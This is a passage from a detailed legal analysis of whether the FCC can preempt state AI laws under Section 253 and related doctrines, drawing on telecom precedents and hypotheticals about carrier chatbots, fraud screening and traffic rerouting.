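The customer-service bot is harder to classify. Customers do not buy it separately, so it may not be an offering. If it only explains a bill, it looks like an information service that comes with the phone plan. If it tests a faulty line and restores the connection, the company could argue that the bot is managing a telecommunications service. The FCC's position in *Mozilla* would weaken that argument, because the bot deals directly with customers. But the classification may not matter much in practice, because requiring the bot to identify itself as AI does not stop anyone from making a call.

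Traffic routing is therefore the best example for supporters of preemption, but they still need to identify a state law that restricts it enough to prevent a company from providing service.

### Whether the FCC has ever regulated software

The attorneys general also write that software is something the FCC "has never sought to regulate". That is hard to accept as written, because in February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers voices generated by AI. The act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. The month before the ruling, some voters in New Hampshire received calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary.

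The FCC's ruling regulates calls. It does not govern how software companies build voice-cloning tools or stop people from using them for films and audiobooks. But it does limit a use of AI, because a caller who uses one of these tools for a robocall now has to follow the FCC's rules.

The FCC has regulated software many times when the software affected calls or radio signals. Another counterexample is its set of rules, in place since 2001, for radios whose software controls how they transmit. In 2019 it also ruled that phone companies could block suspected unwanted calls by default if they used "reasonable analytics" to identify them.

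The robocall ruling does little to help the case for preemption, though. The FCC was applying the 1991 Act's restrictions on artificial voices, and the Act specifically preserves stricter state rules on using such voices for calls within the state. A coalition of 26 state attorneys general had supported the FCC's interpretation, which gave them another way to pursue illegal callers without requiring them to give up any state power.

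Elsewhere in the December filing, the attorneys general make a narrower and better claim, that the FCC had never suggested its authority under Section 253 extended to state oversight of decisions made by software. None of these examples contradicts that claim, because the FCC relied on other provisions in each.

### The copper orders

In March 2026 the FCC did claim power to preempt some state requirements, but they concerned telephone service. It made the claim in an order to help phone companies replace old copper networks. Under Section 214 of the Communications Act, a carrier generally needs the FCC's permission to stop providing a service to a community. Under the order, once the FCC has given permission, a state may not enforce a requirement that directly or in practice forces the carrier to continue the service (Federal Register, 2026).

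The FCC reasoned that old telephone services can carry both in-state and interstate calls over the same network, so a state that makes a carrier keep the in-state part may also keep the interstate part running. Section 214 also allows a carrier with the FCC's permission to stop a service without anyone else's approval, so a state requirement for separate approval conflicts with federal law.

The FCC used the impossibility exception here, as it had in *Mozilla*, but this time Congress had given it authority over the service involved. The FCC has no equivalent authority over AI, since nobody needs its permission to launch or withdraw a chatbot. Even in the familiar field of telecommunications, the FCC was cautious. It refused to declare that all traditional phone service is partly interstate, and it did not rule on any particular state law.

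Two parts of the order could still concern the states in the AI dispute. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates phone companies in the state, had argued that the FCC needed an "unmistakably clear" statement from Congress, a phrase the attorneys general also use in the December filing. The FCC rejected the CPUC's argument because it found Section 214 clear enough, but it could not give that answer for AI laws.

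The FCC also concluded that Section 253(b), which protects state rules on matters such as public safety and consumer rights, is a defense only against preemption under Section 253 itself. If the FCC found another legal basis for preempting AI laws, it could use that reasoning to deny states this defense.

All three commissioners approved the March order, according to a news release from the FCC (2026). In May, AT&T asked the FCC to apply the order to California, where the company is a "carrier of last resort", meaning it must offer basic phone service to anyone in its territory who wants it. AT&T requested a declaration that "any California law or regulation" interfering with its approved plans is preempted, according to a public notice from the FCC (2026).

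The CPUC objected that the request treated California's regulations as a single block, and said AT&T should explain why each provision conflicted with federal law. *Reply Comments of the National Association of State Utility Consumer Advocates* (2026) went further and argued that the FCC had no authority to preempt California's rules.

The FCC was circulating a draft order by 30 October (Neenan, *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules*, 2026) and released the final version on 20 November. It had already approved AT&T's plan to begin ending copper service at more than 184,000 locations (Neenan, *FCC Preempts California Copper Retirement Rules*, 2026), but California had stricter standards for what counts as a replacement.

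In the November order, the FCC preempted California requirements that AT&T get state approval before withdrawing basic service. It also rejected three challenges to its staff's approval of the plan. These details come from a Benton Institute account reposted by TURN, a California consumer group that brought one of the challenges with two other organizations. Gomez, who had approved the March order, dissented.

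In the California case, the FCC listed state requirements that kept a carrier from using a federal permission. It has identified nothing similar for a state AI law. Even there, the FCC's authority is in dispute. California sued the FCC in June over the March order, and the CPUC said it would consider its legal options after the November one, according to Neenan's *California Mulling its Options After FCC Partially Blocks State Copper Rules* (2026). If California wins on authority, the FCC will have less power to preempt even in telephone regulation. If the FCC wins because of Section 214, it will still need a different legal basis to preempt state AI laws.

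## When a state law has the effect of prohibiting telecommunications service

None of the state AI laws in this dispute bans phone service outright, so whether one violates Section 253(a) depends on its effects. Under the usual test, a law has the effect of prohibiting service if it materially inhibits or limits a company's ability to compete in a fair and balanced legal and regulatory environment. The FCC and the courts have used versions of this test since 1997, but they do not fully agree on how much hindrance is "material".

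### From payphones to 5G

In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, traced the "material inhibition" test to a 1997 FCC decision about payphones. A California city had barred companies from installing payphones outdoors on private property. The FCC let the rule stand because companies could still put phones indoors, or outdoors on public property, so the rule did not materially inhibit payphone service.

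The FCC reached the opposite result in another 1997 decision, about a Texas law that made certain new phone companies build out networks. It found that the cost effectively prohibited service. The FCC still quotes that decision's statement that Section 253(a) bars state rules restricting "the means or facilities" a company may use to provide service.

The attorneys general cite the Texas decision to show how demanding the test is, but they do not mention the point about means. A supporter of preemption could use that point, because software that routes calls, like cables and switches, is arguably one of the means by which a carrier provides phone service.

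For several years, some courts required much less proof. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit quoted Section 253(a) without its opening words and concluded that it preempts any local rule that "may" have the effect of prohibiting service. The full sentence begins "No State or local statute or regulation", so "may" means "is allowed to", but without that opening it looked like "might". Companies could then defeat a local rule by pointing to what a city might do with it, and judges struck down rules across the country.

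The Eighth Circuit rejected that interpretation in a case about cables under the streets of St. Louis. Level 3, a network company, had agreed in 1999 to pay the city an annual fee for each foot of conduit. It stopped paying in 2003 and argued that Section 253 preempted the fee, along with conditions such as a performance bond and $500,000 of liability insurance. Beam wrote in *Level 3 Communications, L.L.C. v. City Of St. Louis, Missouri* (2007) that a company need not show an insurmountable obstacle, but it must show "an existing material interference with the ability to compete". Level 3 lost because it admitted it could not say what extra services it would have offered with the money it had paid the city.

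A year later, the Ninth Circuit corrected its own mistake in *Sprint Telephony PCS, L.P. v. County of San Diego* (2008). Sprint had challenged the county's zoning rules for wireless equipment soon after the county adopted them, complaining that officials could refuse permits for vague reasons such as "community character". Judge Graber answered that the mere possibility of a prohibition was not enough for preemption. Officials could abuse their discretion, she wrote, but were more likely to use it to balance wireless service against safety and appearance.

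Judge Graber also gave examples of rules that would fail. A county could not require companies to put all wireless equipment underground if they could show that it works only above ground. It also could not ban equipment within a mile of any road if there were so many roads that companies would have nowhere to build.

Both companies appealed to the Supreme Court. The Justice Department told the justices that the two appeals courts had been right to require an actual effect, and in June 2009 the Court declined to hear either case.

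These decisions are a serious problem for INCOMPAS, which wrote mostly about what state AI laws could cover and what states might adopt. Those arguments could have succeeded under the 2001 interpretation, but since *Sprint*, a company needs to show what a law has done to its service.

In 2018 the FCC applied the test to small cells, the low-power antennas that 5G networks need in large numbers. In its Small Cell Order, it limited the fees that states and cities could charge to roughly their own costs. It presumed that fees were lawful below $500 for an application or $270 a year for each antenna site. It also shortened permit deadlines and restricted local rules about how the equipment looks. In a companion decision, the Moratoria Order, it ruled against freezes on permits.

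In *City of Portland*, the Ninth Circuit rejected local governments' argument that the FCC first had to show that their rules were actually prohibiting service. The FCC had found that above-cost fees, taken together, were holding back 5G nationwide, and the court thought it would be nearly impossible to examine 89,000 state and local governments one by one.

The FCC had evidence for its finding. AT&T reported that it could not deploy small cells in Portland because of annual fees of $3,500 to $7,500 per cell. Economists had also estimated that limiting fees would lead carriers to invest another $2.4 billion in areas that had not been worth serving.

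### How much hindrance is enough

Level 3 might have done better under the FCC's 2018 reasoning. It had complained that paying St. Louis left it less money to spend on service, and the FCC accepted much the same argument about small cells. Level 3's argument failed partly because it offered no evidence. But a company suing a city must also prove its own case, while the FCC can base a national rule on a general pattern. When the Ninth Circuit reviewed the FCC's factual findings about fees, it required only "more than a mere scintilla" of evidence.

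This should worry the states, because a court might not examine the facts very strictly if the FCC collected a credible economic study and statements from carriers about what AI laws had cost them. The FCC has neither so far, and it would also have to explain why compliance costs under many different AI laws add up the way fees on thousands of antennas do.

Judge Bress dissented on fees in *City of Portland*, writing that the FCC had not adequately explained why every fee above a city's costs is an effective prohibition. A fee slightly above those costs may burden a carrier without preventing it from providing service.

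Courts that have considered individual fees have also reached different results, as the FCC acknowledged in its June 2026 wireline proposal:

- The Tenth Circuit struck down Santa Fe's charge of $6,000 a year for a 12-by-18-foot block of concrete because it meant a "massive increase in cost".
- The First Circuit struck down a Puerto Rican town's 5% charge on gross revenue, after considering what such charges would cost if other towns imposed them too.
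- The Sixth Circuit upheld a revenue-based fee in Dearborn, Michigan.
- In 2023 the Tenth Circuit declined to apply the reasoning of the Small Cell Order to wired internet infrastructure, though a federal trial court in New York had seen no reason to limit it to small cells.

For AI laws, the most important disagreement is over whether a rule that hinders improvements to a service effectively prohibits it. In *Sprint*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that a rule causing a "significant gap" in coverage could be an effective prohibition. In the Small Cell Order, the FCC wrote that a rule can also be an effective prohibition if it materially inhibits a company from adding capacity, introducing new services or otherwise improving its service.

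AI tools mostly improve a service that already exists. A carrier that loses its AI fraud filter still reaches the same homes, so a test based on coverage would preempt almost no state AI laws. Under the FCC's broader test, which INCOMPAS's case depends on, a law that kept carriers from using much better tools might count as prohibiting service.

In the wireline inquiry, the FCC asked whether a fee becomes prohibitive when it leads a company to use technology that is "less than ideal" for a project. Under that standard, a carrier could argue that a state law is prohibitive if it makes the carrier replace an AI tool with a less effective one. But the FCC was asking about fees, and it has not adopted that standard.

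The FCC does not treat every burden as a prohibition. When it proposed the 120-day deadline for permits, it said it was looking for the point at which delay effectively prohibits service, not the time a permit should reasonably take. It found too little evidence for the much shorter deadlines some companies wanted. By the same reasoning, a state AI law could be expensive and badly designed without violating Section 253.

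Courts also have less reason to accept the FCC's interpretation than they did in 2020, when the Ninth Circuit deferred to the agency's reasonable reading of unclear language. Judges have not been supposed to defer in this way since 2024. The FCC now expects its interpretations to be at least "persuasive authority" and has asked commenters whether courts would have to follow its proposed rules.

### What the states take from City of Portland

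The attorneys general cite *City of Portland* as a case the FCC lost. The States of Arizona, California, et al. write in a footnote to the December filing that unfounded speculation is not enough for preemption, and that the court struck down the FCC's "malleable and open-ended" objections to local rules on the appearance of small cells.

The court did strike down two of the FCC's limits on those rules. The first would have preempted any appearance rule that burdened small cells more than other infrastructure. The Ninth Circuit rejected it because Congress had allowed local governments to make reasonable distinctions between kinds of equipment. The second required every appearance rule to be "objective". The FCC had claimed that subjective rules raise costs without any public benefit, which the court called "unexplained and unexplainable".

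But the quotation is misapplied. Sprint used "malleable and open-ended" to criticize San Diego County's zoning criteria, and when the court repeated the phrase in 2020, it was describing local criteria, not the FCC's objections.

The ruling on appearance still helps the states. The FCC had assumed that a whole class of local rules inhibited service, and the court asked it to explain why. State AI laws vary far more than those rules, and the FCC has explained much less about how they might affect service.

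But the court upheld most of what was challenged, including the limits on fees, the deadlines and the Moratoria Order. It also rejected Portland's argument that Section 253 covers only laws aimed at telecommunications, so the attorneys general cannot win just by showing that their AI laws are aimed at something else.

The Moratoria Order gives general laws some protection in practice. A general construction rule that merely causes some delay is not a prohibition unless the delay is indefinite or so unreasonably long that it discourages companies from applying for permits. The court relied on this limit when it dismissed Portland's fear that the FCC had outlawed ordinary winter restrictions on digging.

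### The exceptions in Section 253(b) and (c)

A law that fails the test can still survive under one of the exceptions. Judge Beam explained in *Level 3* that the party seeking preemption must first show that a rule violates subsection (a), and that the local government must then prove that subsection (c) protects the rule. Subsection (b) is also worded as an exception, so the same order should apply.

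That weakens the attorneys general's first complaint about subsection (b), that it makes states justify their own laws. In a case about a single law, a state would have to justify the law only after a company had shown that it materially inhibits the company's service. The complaint is more persuasive against a ruling on a whole category of laws. If the FCC declared that AI laws of a certain kind violate subsection (a), Utah might have to defend its law even though nobody had been required to prove anything about that law in particular.

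The other complaint is that the states' interests in AI reach far beyond the purposes listed in subsection (b). This is true of some laws. "Public safety and welfare" and "the rights of consumers" are broad and could cover scams, AI disclosure and most opt-outs, but they are a poorer fit for a law on a dead actor's likeness or a court's power to discipline lawyers.

Many laws, though, would have more trouble meeting the conditions of necessity and competitive neutrality than fitting the list. The FCC has also read the safety exception narrowly. Under the Moratoria Order, a state may freeze construction in an emergency only if the freeze is competitively neutral, necessary to deal with the emergency and limited to the affected area. The Ninth Circuit accepted that reading as a way to stop governments from using safety as a pretext. A state that had to rely on subsection (b) could easily lose,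 so the states would be much safer winning under subsection (a).

Subsection (c) would rarely protect an AI law from preemption. The FCC and several courts have limited it to the actual use of public rights-of-way, such as digging up a street or occupying space beneath it. A city might invoke it to defend a rule that an engineer must check any AI-generated map of buried gas lines before a crew digs, but could not do so for a rule about chatbots.

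### Six groups of state law

The table gives one enacted example from each of the six groups of state law in the December filing. The filing puts deepfakes and explicit images in one group, and its example here is about deepfakes. The filing does not cite the New York law.

| Group | Enacted example | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and explicit images | Florida requires a disclaimer on certain deceptive political ads made with generative AI | People and groups behind the ads |
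| Disclosure of AI | Utah requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI | Companies that supply the chatbots |
| Rent-setting | New York bans software that coordinates rents among landlords | Landlords and software companies |
| Scams | Florida requires consent for certain automated sales calls | Telemarketers |
| Identity protection | California restricts digital replicas of dead performers made without their heirs' consent | Producers and distributors |
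| Opt-outs from automated decisions | Virginia lets consumers opt out of profiling for certain important decisions | Companies that handle many people's data, which can include carriers |

The footnote on rents is the weakest of the six. It cites five bills and one statute, but the statute is the Florida law on political ads, which the filing also cites for deepfakes. New York enacted its ban in October 2025, two months before the filing. The footnote on opt-outs is much stronger because it cites privacy statutes from 17 states, though not Colorado's AI Act.

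To test any of these laws under Section 253, the FCC or a court would need to take four steps:

1. Identify a telecommunications service and a company that provides it or wants to.
2. Work out what the law makes that company do or stop doing.
3. Look for evidence that the law keeps the company from offering the service, or materially inhibits its ability to compete.
4. If there is such evidence, decide whether subsection (b) or (c) protects the law.

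Florida's law on political ads, for example, requires the people behind an ad to add a disclaimer. If the service is ordinary telephone service and the company is AT&T, AT&T can still carry calls just as it did before. The analysis therefore ends at the second step, and Florida doesn't have to explain why the law is necessary.

The same conclusion applies to the laws on mental health chatbots, rents and dead performers, and to Tennessee's law on AI-generated sexual images of children, which is also in the filing. These laws might affect a carrier indirectly if, for example, a chatbot company closed and its customers used less data. But that would mainly affect broadband, which is an information service, and nobody has shown that it would prevent a company from offering phone service.

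The laws on scams are closer to telecommunications because several of them regulate phone calls. The filing cites laws from Florida, Oklahoma and Maryland that restrict automated sales calls whether or not the caller uses AI. Telemarketers may make fewer calls because of these laws, and carriers may lose some business. But any carrier can still enter the market and connect calls. If lost calls were enough for an effective prohibition, every state rule against unwanted sales calls would be at risk of preemption.

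The attorneys general write that none of the six groups of laws is "remotely related" to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks. That is right for most of these laws but too strong for opt-outs. A phone company makes automated decisions about its customers, and a general privacy law can apply to it as it does to a bank or a shop.

### Three harder cases

The harder cases involve the tools that carriers use in their own businesses, which were INCOMPAS's main concern.

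Suppose a state requires every business to tell customers when they are chatting with AI. A phone company that uses a chatbot to answer billing questions would have to add a sentence at the start of each conversation. Some customers may then ask for a person, which costs the company more.

This law clearly applies to a carrier, but the burden is small and the carrier can still sell phone service to anyone. The law resembles the requirements in *Sprint* that companies camouflage some of their equipment and keep it a modest distance from property lines. Judge Graber called those conditions "reasonable and responsible".

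INCOMPAS could reply that 50 states might require 50 different messages, and that the FCC has considered the combined effect of many small burdens before. But this case still supports the states. In 2018 the FCC had evidence that fees were stopping construction. A carrier would need similar evidence that disclosure rules were keeping it from offering or improving its phone service, which is hard to imagine. Even with that evidence, the state could argue that the rule protects consumers under subsection (b) and treats all competitors alike.

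Suppose a state lets people opt out of any important automated decision, with no exception for fraud screening. A carrier uses software to check 10,000 applications for new phone lines a day, and an employee needs ten minutes to check one by hand. The carrier would need about 17 extra staff hours a day if 1% of applicants opted out, and about 417 if 25% did.

The first figure looks like an ordinary business cost, but the second might materially inhibit a small carrier's ability to compete, depending on the carrier's size and profits. Section 253(a) protects "any entity", so a state could not defend the law just by showing that AT&T can afford to comply.

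If the same right applied to individual calls, scammers could opt out of screening, and employees could not check each call before the phone rang. The filter would become almost useless. Phone service would still work as it did before these filters existed, so the law would probably survive a coverage test. But under the FCC's broader test, the carrier could argue that the law had kept it from improving its service. The state would also struggle to show that a rule that helps scammers is necessary to protect consumers.

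Such a law might also conflict with the FCC's own rules on robocalls. That would be conflict preemption, which does not depend on Section 253.

Actual privacy laws are usually more carefully written. Virginia's opt-out covers decisions about things like housing, credit, employment and health care, and the law separately allows companies to detect and prevent fraud. A carrier there would have trouble showing that the law interferes with its fraud screening at all, which supports the states' position. The invented version still supports INCOMPAS's more limited point that a badly written AI law could hinder a carrier.

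**Automated rerouting.** Finally, a narrower version of the invented law on human approval might cover only automated decisions to reroute telephone traffic. If a carrier's software makes 20,000 such changes a day and each approval takes three minutes, the approvals would take 1,000 staff hours a day.

The carrier would need about 42 people approving changes at all times. If each hour of work cost $50, the law would cost the carrier about $18 million a year. A national carrier could pay that, but a regional one might not be able to. However, a smaller network would probably reroute traffic less often.

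The delay would do more damage than the cost. Software can reroute traffic almost instantly, but under this law each change would take at least three minutes. The problem would be worst in an emergency. If a storm damaged several cables and the software proposed 2,000 changes at once, 42 people would need almost two and a half hours to approve them all. Many calls, possibly including emergency calls, would fail in the meantime.

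Courts have required this kind of effect. The law would interfere with the telephone service itself, and the carrier could prove it with staffing records and counts of failed calls. The carrier could also cite the FCC's Texas decision, because the state would be restricting the means by which the carrier provides service.

The state might answer, as in the payphone case, that the carrier has alternatives, such as going back to fixed routes that engineers plan in advance. But a carrier that could not respond quickly to congestion or broken cables would probably offer much worse service than competitors in other states. Because the test protects the carrier's ability to compete, the carrier would not have to show that every call had become impossible.

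The law would probably not qualify for either exception. The state could argue under subsection (b) that human approval protects public safety or the quality of service. But it would have to show that approving every change in advance was necessary, even though the delays could themselves endanger people. Subsection (c) would not apply, because the law does not concern the use of streets or other rights-of-way.

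This case therefore supports INCOMPAS. But the law is hypothetical, and INCOMPAS did not identify a real one close to it. Even if a state did pass such a law, the FCC could preempt the requirement that carriers wait for approval and still let the state require them to keep records of automated changes and have engineers review the changes afterward.

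## Whether Congress gave the FCC power over state AI laws

If a state AI law did hinder telephone service, the FCC would still need power from Congress to override it. The attorneys general argue that Congress never gave the FCC that power. They run four separate arguments together in a few pages of the December filing:

- A federal agency can preempt state law only within the authority that Congress has delegated to it.
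- Congress must speak unmistakably before a court will read a statute to upset the usual balance between federal and state power. This is the clear-statement rule.
- Congress must clearly authorize an agency to decide a question of vast economic and political significance. This is the major questions doctrine.
- The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government.

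Only the argument about delegated authority applies to everything the FCC might do. The other three count mostly against a sweeping ruling.

### Delegated authority

In the early 1980s the FCC told states to use its methods for calculating how quickly telephone equipment loses value. This affected phone bills, because depreciation made up 10% to 15% of the revenue companies needed from in-state service. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the states. The Communications Act denied the FCC jurisdiction over charges and practices for in-state service. Justice Brennan wrote that "an agency may not confer power upon itself," and the Court held that a federal policy of encouraging competition could not overcome the Act's limit.

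The phone companies had made an argument much like INCOMPAS's. They said that if states made them recover their costs too slowly, they would invest less and the national network would suffer. The Court answered that harm to a federal policy matters only when the agency is acting within the authority Congress gave it. By that reasoning, neither the AI Action Plan nor a national interest in leading on AI can give the FCC power over state AI laws.

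The FCC replies that Congress did delegate authority in this case. Congress had barred the FCC from regulating the subject at issue in *Louisiana*, but Section 253(d) orders the FCC to preempt, and Section 253(a) covers both interstate and in-state service. The attorneys general also cite the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), which helps the FCC on this point. The Court let the FCC override stricter local technical standards for cable television and explained that properly authorized regulations can preempt state law just as statutes can.

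In the wireline proposal, the FCC tentatively concluded that it may also rely on its general rulemaking powers, including Section 201(b). The Supreme Court held in *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999) that Section 201(b) lets the FCC make rules to carry out the 1996 Act's local competition provisions. But the power to carry out Section 253 does not include the power to expand it. The FCC also asked for "additional sources of authority" to deal with permits and fees. A week earlier, the trade association INCOMPAS had urged the FCC in its *Ex Parte Letter Eliminating Barriers to Wireline Deployments* (2026) to ask more questions about its legal authority. If supporters want firmer legal ground for rules on permits, they need it far more for rules that preempt state AI laws.

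The dispute is over how much power Congress gave the FCC. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* reports that Carr said states may be regulating "a portion of AI services" too heavily. According to a Congressional Research Service report quoted in the article, the FCC can preempt rules on a communications service only if it has jurisdiction over that service. The article also quotes Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a group that promotes an open internet, who wrote that the question "isn't even a close call". Feld argued that neither AI companies nor the broadband providers that connect people to them offer telecommunications service.

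Feld is right about most AI products, so the delegated-authority argument defeats preemption of nearly every law in the December filing. It would not defeat preemption of a law that actually prevented phone service, because the FCC has jurisdiction over phone service.

### Who decides what Section 253 means

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), a case about deadlines for wireless permits, the Supreme Court extended this deference to an agency's view of its own jurisdiction. Under that approach, the FCC could have argued that "effect of prohibiting" is unclear and that its reading, which covered AI laws, was reasonable.

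The Court ended this kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency has held it consistently since soon after Congress passed the law. The FCC would be offering a new reading of a 30-year-old statute. It could claim expertise about what happens to calls when a network loses its routing software, but not about deepfakes or rents.

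Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion. Section 253(d) applies when "the Commission determines" that a state requirement violates the statute, and the FCC could argue that these words let it judge how much a given law hinders service. A court would still decide the limits of that discretion, including whether it could ever cover a law about chatbots.

The Supreme Court also left earlier decisions in place, so *City of Portland* remains a precedent in the Ninth Circuit even though the judges deferred to the FCC. That helps the FCC defend its broad test for effective prohibition, at least for fees and permits. But in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges in enforcement suits need not follow the FCC's interpretation of a statute. A company that used an FCC interpretation as a defense against a state AI law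 might still have to persuade the judge that the interpretation was correct.

Neither the December nor the January filing cites *Loper Bright*, which is surprising because the decision strengthens every argument the states make about the meaning of Section 253.

### The clear-statement rule

The attorneys general take the rule from *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991). Missouri's constitution required most state judges to retire at 70, and some judges sued under a federal law against age discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled for Missouri because a state's choice of who may serve as a judge is part of how it governs itself, and Congress had not made it "unmistakably clear" that the federal law covered judges.

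The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to Section 253 itself in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), another Missouri case. In 1997 the state had barred its cities from selling telecommunications service. A group of cities and city-owned utilities asked the FCC to preempt the ban because Section 253(a) protects the ability of "any entity" to provide service. The FCC refused, although it thought the ban was bad policy, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal 8–1. Justice Souter wrote that "any entity" could include a city, but that Section 253(a) is "hardly forthright enough to pass *Gregory*". Justices Scalia and Thomas would have decided the case on that ground alone.

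*Nixon* is the states' best precedent because eight justices refused to give the broad words of Section 253(a) their broadest meaning. But Missouri was controlling its own cities, whereas most state AI laws regulate private companies. Justice Souter contrasted Missouri's case with the "familiar" kind of preemption, in which federal law frees a private company from state regulation. His example was cigarette advertising, where state law "just drops out".

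In the Department of Justice's reply brief in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League*, which lists FCC lawyers as counsel, the government argued that *Gregory* applies when federal law affects the structure of a state's government. The FCC could repeat that argument and say that *Gregory* does not apply to state laws about private companies. But the government also made a concession in the brief that helps the states. It wrote that Section 253(b) saves state laws that ban deceptive business practices, which would include many laws about scams and some about AI disclosure.

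The rule fits best where a state regulates its own use of AI. A legislature that told state agencies not to use AI to decide welfare claims would be organizing its own government, much as Missouri did. The attorneys general quote *Nixon* in the December filing when they discuss governments' use of AI to fight wildfires and manage water.

For laws about private companies, the states could use a different case that they do not cite, *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). The Supreme Court blocked a federal freeze on evictions during the pandemic. Although the freeze applied to private landlords, the Court still required "exceedingly clear language" from Congress, partly because states traditionally regulate landlords and tenants. State laws on rent-setting software also concern landlords and tenants.

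The FCC has lost one case under the clear-statement rule. In 2015 it tried to override limits that Tennessee and North Carolina had placed on city-run broadband. It relied on another part of the 1996 Act, Section 706, which tells it to remove barriers to infrastructure investment. The Sixth Circuit ruled for the states in *Tennessee v. FCC* (2016) because Congress had not clearly authorized the FCC to override those limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* lists community broadband among the areas where opponents have challenged FCC preemption or where the FCC's authority is uncertain.

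The FCC would have a better argument under Section 253 than under Section 706, because Section 253 is an express preemption provision. Congress clearly meant to displace state laws that stop private companies from offering telephone service, but it is not clear that it meant to displace a state's laws on rents, fraud and privacy whenever software is involved. The clear-statement rule therefore gives states a good defense against a sweeping ruling, but a weak one when their law blocks a carrier's network tools.

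### Section 601(c)(1)

The states also overlooked Section 601(c)(1) of the 1996 Act, which bars courts from reading the Act to "modify, impair, or supersede" federal, state or local law "unless expressly so provided". This limit applies to Section 253 because Congress added that section through the 1996 Act.

The provision does not save a law that violates Section 253(a), because Congress expressly provided for preemption there, even though the phrase "have the effect of prohibiting" is broad. The states could reasonably argue that a court should not stretch those words to cover distant effects, such as lower demand for data, but a court might reach the same result from the word "prohibiting" alone.

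Section 601(c)(1) helps the states more if the FCC relies on something other than Section 253. If the FCC argued that state AI laws frustrate the 1996 Act's general goal of encouraging new technology, the states could answer that a general goal is not an express provision. They could reply similarly to a company that cited the Eighth Circuit's *Lange* decision to argue that the Act's definition of information services implies a ban on state regulation.

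Section 601(c)(1) does not rule out all implied preemption, however. In *Farina v. Nokia* (2010), the Third Circuit held that the FCC's limits on radiation from cell phones preempted a state lawsuit about phone safety despite that provision. A state AI law that directly conflicted with a valid FCC rule, such as a rule on robocalls, would still be at risk of preemption.

### The major questions doctrine

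The clear-statement rule protects states from Congress, and it applies even when no agency is involved. The major questions doctrine concerns the division of power between Congress and the executive branch. Courts use it when an agency claims an enormous new power under an old or vague statute.

The attorneys general first cite *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), a precursor to the doctrine that also involved the FCC. Congress had let the FCC "modify" the requirement that phone companies file their rates with the agency. The FCC relied on this power to excuse every long-distance company except AT&T from filing. The Supreme Court held that "modify" means to make moderate changes, and that the FCC had changed the basic design of the law.

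The FCC could easily distinguish *MCI*, because Congress used a much stronger verb in Section 253(d), "shall preempt". But that would not really answer the states' complaint that the FCC would have to stretch "telecommunications service" to include the effects of laws about almost anything.

They also cite *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022). OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had told employers with at least 100 workers to require either vaccination against COVID-19 or weekly testing, a rule that covered about 84 million people. The Supreme Court blocked the rule because Congress had let OSHA regulate workplace dangers, not public health in general, and OSHA had never adopted a rule like it.

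The comparison with AI is close because the virus was present in workplaces, as AI is in telephone networks, but both also exist almost everywhere else. The FCC has never used Section 253 against a general law about software, and a ruling on all such laws would affect medicine, housing and elections. But the Court said that OSHA could regulate special risks in particular jobs, such as research with the virus. Supporters of preemption can cite that passage to argue that the FCC may deal with AI inside telephone networks.

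The Supreme Court decided its latest major questions case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), after both filings. Six justices held that a 1977 emergency law did not let the President impose tariffs, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, noting that no president had used the law for tariffs in half a century. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the result as three camps.

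The split means the states should not rely on the doctrine alone. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that for a majority of the justices, a question's significance is not enough to trigger the doctrine. The states would also have to show that the FCC's claim is unusually broad and has no precedent, which should be easy if the FCC tries to preempt state AI laws in general. They would also have a good chance with the three justices who prefer ordinary interpretation, because most AI products do not meet the definition of "telecommunications service."

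Congress's recent behavior gives the states some further support. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court counted Congress's repeated refusal to pass a similar program against the agency. The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, would limit new state obligations on AI developers in only three areas. It would be odd for Congress to consider so narrow a limit if the FCC had held a much wider power since 1996.

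Legislators' actions in 2025 or 2026 are weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant, and legislators may reject a bill for many reasons. The moratorium was also far broader than a ruling about telephone networks would be, so its defeat does not show that Congress opposes a narrow ruling.

### The Tenth Amendment and the lawyer's brief

The attorneys general of Arizona, California and other states base their Tenth Amendment argument partly on the example of a state court disciplining a lawyer for citations invented by AI. They call federal interference in such a case "passing strange and unconstitutional".

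It would be strange for the FCC to stop a state from disciplining a lawyer, but a court could prevent it without relying on the Constitution. Section 253(a) does not apply because disciplining a lawyer does not stop anyone from offering phone service. The example shows how absurd the broadest reading of the FCC's question would be, but neither the FCC nor INCOMPAS proposed preempting lawyer discipline.

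If an agency tried to preempt state AI laws, the states would probably win under the clear-statement rule. In *American Bar Association v. FTC* (2005), the D.C. Circuit stopped the Federal Trade Commission from treating lawyers as financial institutions under a privacy law, partly because states have long regulated lawyers and Congress had not clearly authorized the agency to do so. The Supreme Court similarly read the statute in *Gregory* narrowly to avoid a possible constitutional problem.

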